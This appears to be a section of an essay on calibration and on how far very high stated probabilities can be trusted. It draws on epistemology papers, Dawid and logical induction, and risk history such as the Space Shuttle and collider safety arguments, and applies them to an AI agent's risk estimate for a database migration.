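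A reasoner who didn't bracket her reasoning, or set it aside when judging its reliability, could argue her way out of any warning. Schoenfield (2014), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at his altitude get such calculations right only half the time. He says he has calculated that there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when he is right. A pilot whose calculation was wrong could make the same argument with the same conviction.

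### Matching confidence to reliability

Calibrationists hold that a reasoner's confidence should equal their expected reliability, estimated without using the reasoning in doubt. For example, if pilots at a given altitude are right 50% of the time, a pilot at that altitude should be 50% confident in their conclusion.

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, compares judging one's own reasoning to reading a thermometer. If a thermometer is right half the time, someone with no other information should be 50% confident in its reading, and perhaps people should treat their own conclusions the same way. White explores this idea without fully endorsing it. It would mean that people could not trust their own opinion over someone else's unless they already had reason to think they were more reliable.

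Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015), test the idea on Anton, an anaesthetist choosing between dose A and dose B. He studies the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast that leave doctors right about such doses only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but neither of them knows this. Under the rule that White discusses, Anton should be 60% confident in B.

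But suppose his colleague Anna studies the same evidence, wrongly concludes that A is right, and hears the same confession. Under the same rule, she should be 60% confident in A, and she would be as rational as Anton even though she misread the evidence. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose a different rule, Evidential Calibration, which assigns 60% confidence to whichever answer the evidence actually favours. Under this rule, both doctors should be 60% confident in B.

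### Believing what the evidence supports

Other philosophers think Anton should stay confident in B, because his evidence still supports it as strongly as before. They disagree about what he should think of his own reasoning.

Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), starts from the premise that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose the evidence requires Anton to be confident in B, but the chef's story makes it rational for him to believe that this confidence is forbidden. Being confident in B while believing that would violate the premise. Titelbaum concludes that misleading evidence can never make it rational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires. If Anton reasoned correctly, he should stand by his answer and his reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz object that such views would allow Anton to repeat the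 cocky pilot's argument by telling the chef that he must be immune, since he is sure of the dose and the evidence supports it.

Brian Weatherson, as Sliwa and Horowitz describe his view, treats what Anton should believe about the dose and what he should believe about his reasoning as separate questions. The medical evidence settles the first, and the chef's story settles the second. Anton can then be confident that dose B is right while doubting that his evidence supports it. Defenders of this separation compare it with ethics, where it may be true both that Sally ought to do something and that she ought to believe she has most reason not to do it.

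Sliwa and Horowitz reply with a case in which Anton chooses doses for a long series of patients. If he is 95% confident in each of 100 doses, he would expect about 95 to be right, although doctors who have eaten the mushrooms get 60 right on average. He could then conclude, without anyone checking a dose, that the mushrooms had not affected him. Weatherson's side could answer that Anton should not use his own answers to judge his reliability, but it would then have to explain why he may rely on those answers to treat patients.

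### A dilemma for calibrationists

Schoenfield is sympathetic to calibrationism but argues that both versions fail as accounts of rational belief.

If reasoners only have to match their confidence in whatever answer they reach to their reliability, rationality becomes too easy. Schoenfield gives the example of someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins who sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Her record would make her confident belief rational, although it rests on the gambler's fallacy. One could say instead that matching confidence to reliability is necessary for a rational belief but not enough. Then a pilot who had miscalculated whether he had enough fuel would have no rational option. He could argue that if it is rational for him to become less confident and turn back, his calculation must have been right, so he has enough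 fuel and doesn't need to turn back.

Evidential Calibration avoids this but loses much of its justification. People trust a thermometer's reading, but following this rule is like trusting the true temperature whatever the thermometer shows. The rule is also hard to follow, because the pilot would have to know which answer the evidence supports, and he can no longer trust himself to judge that.

The rule also gives strange results for people who are usually wrong. Suppose a man looks at weather data and concludes that tomorrow will be sunny. A perfectly trustworthy oracle tells him that the data point to rain and that he nearly always reads such data backwards. His expected reliability is close to zero, so under Evidential Calibration he should assign a probability close to zero to rain, the answer the data support. He should then be confident of sunshine while knowing that the data point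 to rain. Sliwa and Horowitz mention an argument by Andy Egan and Adam Elga that nobody can coherently believe that their own beliefs are mostly wrong. Schoenfield answers that this may be true of a person's final beliefs but not of their first judgements, which they can still correct.

Schoenfield herself suggests treating calibrationism as advice on how to reason, and leaving the question of what the evidence supports to a separate theory. On this view, the pilot gives his answer the confidence that his reliability justifies, though an outsider who can check the calculation may still say that he misread the evidence. She only sketches this view, but it fits the pilot's situation better than either alternative. A pilot who has miscalculated also believes that he is following the evidence, so advice to follow the evidence cannot help him find his mistake.

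A company that recalibrates its agent's estimates follows the same advice. The corrected estimate can be well calibrated even if the agent reasoned badly about the move.

### Why a coherent reasoner expects to be calibrated

A reasoner can't establish its reliability without an outside record just by checking that its probabilities are consistent. The statistician A. P. Dawid showed why in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A coherent Bayesian is a reasoner whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them by those laws after learning something new. Dawid proved that if such a reasoner forecasts one event after another and learns each result before the next forecast, it must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run, whether or not it will be.

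The idea behind the proof is simple. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the error Yᵢ − pᵢ is zero on average, whatever has happened before. The forecaster therefore expects the errors to cancel out. For n forecasts,

expected value of (average error)² ≤ 1/(4n),

so the average error should typically be no more than 5 percentage points after 100 forecasts and half a point after 10,000. In the limit it goes to zero with probability 1. The same is true of any endless series of forecasts that one can pick out before seeing the results, such as all those of 90%.

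All of these probabilities are the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't show whether the forecasts will be calibrated. For example, suppose two coherent forecasters predict whether each of a series of database moves will succeed. The first is convinced that every move has an independent 90% chance of success. The second initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Both are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. After 60 moves, 36 have succeeded. The second forecaster now gives the next move a 37/62 chance, or about 60%. The first still says 90%, although by their own probabilities a result this bad had only about a one in a billion chance. If the true rate is 60%, the first forecaster's predictions will always be 30 points too high, even though they remain coherent.

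A reasoner who says that 90% of their 90% forecasts will come true is only repeating the forecasts. A coherent forecaster gives long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, so they cannot treat it as a real possibility, even though it can happen. Dawid considered this damaging to the theory that rational belief requires only coherence.

David Oakes's 1985 paper *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* showed that no set of starting probabilities guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever happens. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method could prevent the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more and cause it whenever the forecast is lower. In an endless series of forecasts, at least one of these cases would recur forever, and the forecasts in it would never become calibrated because they would always miss in the same direction by at least 50 percentage points.

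Oakes's result rules out a guarantee, but a forecaster can still be calibrated in practice, because the outcomes of database moves aren't usually chosen to defeat the forecaster. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated even against an opponent who does choose outcomes this way, by picking forecasts partly at random, as long as the opponent has to act before seeing the pick. But this method requires no understanding of the events being forecast.

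### Doubting one's own mathematics

Dawid's coherent forecaster could never make the pilot's mistake, because the laws of probability require it to give every provable mathematical statement a probability of 100%. It therefore already has the right answer to every calculation. Real reasoners need probabilities for calculations they have not finished or may have got wrong.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues offered a theory of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). They consider an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a separate program keeps proving theorems. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. They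 proved that such algorithms exist by constructing one.

Calibration follows from this definition. Suppose the algorithm kept pricing certain statements at 90 cents and only 60% of them turned out to be true. A trader could sell those tickets forever and gain an average of 30 cents on each. A logical inductor must therefore eventually correct its prices. If the truth about each statement comes out soon enough, the average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the average gap is only guaranteed to return close to zero repeatedly.

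Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust. If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, then in the limit its current probability for that statement, under that supposition, is at least about 70%. The inductor also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately. A reasoner can therefore have detailed beliefs about its own judgement without losing its confidence step by step, as Hume thought it must. But the proof assumes that the algorithm runs as designed, so it can't reassure a reasoner in the pilot's position, who doubts whether their brain is working properly.

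All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing an algorithm's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. One could replace a logical inductor's first million days of prices with random numbers, and every theorem would still apply. Someone who knows only that an algorithm is a logical inductor therefore cannot tell whether today's probabilities are any good. Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

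## How far can a very high stated probability be believed?

Suppose the agent estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the database move will permanently destroy customer data. By the rule of three, the company would need about three million moves without such a loss to confirm that figure. It plans to make only one, so it can only examine the argument behind the number. Perhaps the agent reasons that three things would have to go wrong together (a faulty copy, an unreadable backup and an early deletion of the old data) and gives each a chance of one in a hundred.

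### When the argument may be wrong

The multiplication gives the true risk only if the argument is sound. The three events might share a cause, or the agent might have the wrong server in mind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

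P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The agent has supplied only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of losing the data if it is. The risk is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the agent had stated one in a billion instead, the answer would still be about 1 in 2,000.

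The same doubt about the argument barely changes an ordinary estimate. If the agent states an 85% chance of success, and the move would have a 50% chance if the argument were flawed, a 1% chance of a flaw lowers the estimate to 84.65%. Doubts about a stated risk of one in a million also almost always push it up rather than cancel out. Ord and colleagues point out that practically any risk that applies when the argument fails will raise the total.

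### How often careful arguments are wrong

An argument of this kind has a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations. Ord and colleagues give examples of failure in each. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

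They also collected error rates from several fields.

| What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Hospital medicines given with a dose error | about 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
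| Spreadsheets in real use that contain errors | about 88% |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) misreports the 11% figure, which it cites from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. It gives the figure as one in ten articles, but they wrote about results, and an article usually contains several.

These rates don't measure the chance that a safety argument fails, because retractions miss many serious flaws and most of the flawed statistics were rounding and transcription errors, which need not change a conclusion. A closer case is the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared the collider might create a form of matter that would turn the whole planet into the same matter. The argument relied on the fact that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, and it put the risk below two in a billion per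 year. If each of its about 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. After allowing for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure, so the argument's conclusion held despite the flaw. Evidence about how often arguments are flawed therefore does not show how likely a disaster is when the argument against it is flawed. Ord and colleagues call that probability the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

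### Can two guesses justify any alarm?

The 1% and 5% in the example were guesses, and other guesses give very different answers. This table shows the total risk when the stated risk is one in a million.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 5% | Risk if flawed: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
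| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

The Reflective Altruism blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to arguments that give a "nontrivial" probability to an implausible claim without much new evidence. According to the post, the stakes can then look high merely because of the number chosen, so the probability itself needs extensive argument.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that, under their formula, nobody should even drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks balance. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take stated risks at face value. If their method would raise a risk from one in a billion to one in a million,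 the weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds more directly to the complaint about guesses. Risk managers often have only rough, disputed probabilities from expert judgment, and they have to use them to make decisions because doing nothing is also a decision.

I think the better reply is that the person who states one in a million is guessing too, because the figure can be right only if the second term of the formula is smaller than one in a million. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the risk if there is a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and someone should have to defend that. Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk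 of destroying the Earth given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low. The safety report had therefore not justified such high confidence in the collider's safety, though this does not show that the collider was dangerous.

Independent arguments can shrink the second term. CERN's analysis of black holes gave three: tiny black holes would decay at once; any stable ones would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger; and even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that still exist. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, all three would be flawed in one case in a million. Three arguments from the same language model would give much less protection, because they could all rest on the same false belief.

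### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a good test of very high stated probabilities, because people gave widely different figures for its safety and it then flew many times. After the shuttle Challenger broke up during its launch in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, compared the estimates. Working engineers put the risk of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one. (A NASA director later gave the official estimate from before the accident as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.)

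NASA's *The Space Shuttle* counts 135 missions. Two ended in disaster, Challenger's and, in 2003, Columbia's, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and anything from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 is plausible.

The risk also changed over the years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at earlier dates. The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell by almost a factor of ten in all, mainly after the two accidents. Accounts differ on the exact figure for the first flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a figure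 from Hamlin's study of 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of a NASA analysis that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

These figures also come from a model, so they deserve some of the same suspicion, but they fit the record. At those odds, NASA had about a one-in-four chance of losing at most one of its first 25 flights, and it lost one. If the figures are right, even the engineers' estimate of the risk was about ten times too low at the start.

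There were strong hints of the real risk at the time, although the shuttle's programme manager told the newspaper that there had been no way to know it. Feynman reports that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, which would give about 1 in 25 per shuttle flight because each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, and that NASA replaced this figure with an assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

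This record could have supplied the second guess in the formula. A manager who was 90% sure of the argument for 1 in 100,000, and who would otherwise have expected the ordinary 1 in 25, should have put the risk at

0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 ≈ 0.004,

or 1 in 250. The 90% is still a guess, but the manager would have had to be more than 99.9% sure of the argument to get below 1 in 25,000.

Extreme numbers can also be too pessimistic. Jones describes a NASA analysis that gave the Apollo moon programme less than a 5% chance of success. Apollo reached the moon on time and lost no astronauts in space, although three had died in a fire on the ground. NASA's administrator had stopped the risk analysis for fear that such figures would do harm, and Apollo's success then seemed to show that NASA did not need it.

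### How much do detailed analyses miss?

The managers' figure was based on hardly any analysis, so it may exaggerate how wrong a careful calculation would be. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how many times greater the total risk was than the risk from causes that engineers knew and understood at the time. The ratio was about 5 for the shuttle just before the Challenger flight, about 10 for the early Soyuz family of rockets, which the Soviet Union developed in a great hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas. For Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, the two risks were almost equal.

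Nuclear reactors gave a similar result. Three had melted down in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, while a detailed study had predicted one per 20,000. This fourfold difference is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because even if the prediction had been exactly right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more meltdowns.

Benjamin and colleagues use such data to suggest how much to add to a calculated risk. The margin ranges from nothing, for a system with at least 125 real uses and a failure rate that has levelled off, to nine times the calculated risk, for new technology built under extreme time pressure. At the upper end, a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 could become 1 in 100. This makes the allowance for unknown causes less arbitrary, although most of the data come from spaceflight.

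When the stated risk is tiny, the rule corrects it much less than the formula does. The rule would raise a risk of 1 in a million to at most 1 in 100,000, while the formula gave 1 in 2,000 in the earlier example. The rocket and reactor data can't show which is more accurate at such low risks, because the lowest calculated risk among them was 1 in 20,000, for the reactors.

### Past procedures of the same kind

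For a procedure that happens once, the company can start with the failure rate of similar procedures. This assumes that the new procedure is no harder than is typical for the group, and the result depends on which group the company chooses. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 1 in 11, which is more than twice the rate in the range safety officer's collection. Feynman's figure for mature rockets is half the officer's rate, and he thought that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring it below 1 in 100. Each narrower group is more like the shuttle, but there is less evidence about it and the estimate rests more on judgment.

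NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had no crew. They wrote that with people on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A crew is a reason to take more care, but it takes evidence to show how much that care improves the chance of success. The company would make the same mistake if it ignored its 3% failure rate in past moves because everyone would be especially careful with the customer database.

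A new design should also be compared with other new designs. The rocket that preceded Delta failed in five of its first ten launches, and in the four programmes that Benjamin and colleagues compared, the risk of failure typically took about 40 flights to halve. If the company is using a new version of the agent or a new kind of server, the company's first few moves with earlier versions are a better guide than its last hundred moves.

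### Rehearsals

A rehearsal on a copy tests this particular move, but the result carries over only if the rehearsal can fail in every way the real move can. A test server may have no customers placing orders and no billing software sending requests. Suppose the company runs 300 rehearsals without a failure, which leaves a failure rate of at most about 1%. If there is a 10% chance that the live move differs in some way that matters, and a 50% chance that it fails if it does, the total risk could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Running 3,000 rehearsals would lower this only to 5.1%.

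The shuttle's earlier flights were in effect tests for Challenger's last launch, but they had all been in warmer weather. The cold impaired the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints.

Engineers had also seen hot gas erode these rings on earlier flights. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA's formula for predicting the erosion was also often wrong by a factor of two, so a margin of three was thin.

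A company should therefore record minor failures in each rehearsal as well as whether it succeeded. If the agent lost rows in four of 20 rehearsals and recovered them every time, all 20 would count as successes, but the lost rows would still be informative. Ord and colleagues recommend using minor failures as a check on very small probabilities. If the argument for a one-in-a-million chance of failure also implies that lost rows should be rare, those four cases are evidence against it.

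### Parts that repeat often

Some parts of a rare procedure happen often enough to measure. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands. At roughly 500 seconds per mission, that equals 500 missions for a single engine, far more than the shuttle had flown. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he thought the risk to the mission from such surprises was no lower than 1 in 500. Estimates of the total risk from the engines ranged from one or two in 100, by an independent engineer, to 1 in 100,000, by NASA's management. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, so even engineers could give unrealistic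 numbers.

The company could do the same with copied tables. If five of the agent's 50,000 past copies were bad, a database with 200 tables has about a 2% chance of at least one bad copy. This estimate assumes that copying works the same way inside the real move, and it leaves out failures caused by interactions between parts. In the Challenger accident, for example, a leak from a booster burned through the fuel tank beside it. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such interactions.

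The definition of failure must also stay the same. Aviation regulators counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When NASA found cracks in many of the shuttle's blades, some people proposed counting only a complete break. Feynman observed that no engine had ever failed by that definition.

### The record at the same stated level

The company can also collect other tasks for which the agent stated 99.9% and see how many succeeded. It would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to support the figure, but they can be short and varied, so this may be the only one of the four checks that can reach that many. The check assumes that a stated 99.9% is as reliable on the new procedure as on the earlier tasks. This was not true of CodeLlama, whose confidence stayed the same on harder programming tasks while its success rate fell sharply.

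A large record of easy work can hide overconfidence on difficult work. Suppose the agent stated 99.9% for 3,000 routine jobs and failed three, which matches its estimate exactly. It also stated 99.9% for 20 difficult jobs and failed four. Its success rate over all 3,020 jobs was 99.8%, which looks excellent, but it failed 20% of the difficult ones. A one-off move of the company's most important database is probably more like the difficult jobs than the routine ones.

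### When the new procedure is harder than anything tested

All four checks can fail together if the live database is much larger than any the agent has moved. The past moves, the rehearsals, the copied tables and the agent's record would all come from easier work, so their agreement would add little evidence.

The company can rehearse with databases of increasing size and see whether failures become more common. That would reveal a gradual trend but could miss a sudden change, such as a backup that no longer fits on the disk. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries that people had used for nine years before someone found a bug. The bug appeared only with very large lists, so successful searches through smaller ones, however many, would not have exposed it.

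For a move beyond the tested range, the company may do better to limit the damage from a flawed argument than to keep refining the probability. It could keep the old server intact for a month after the switch and save new orders somewhere the agent cannot delete them. Together, these steps would help even if the failure had a cause nobody had thought of.
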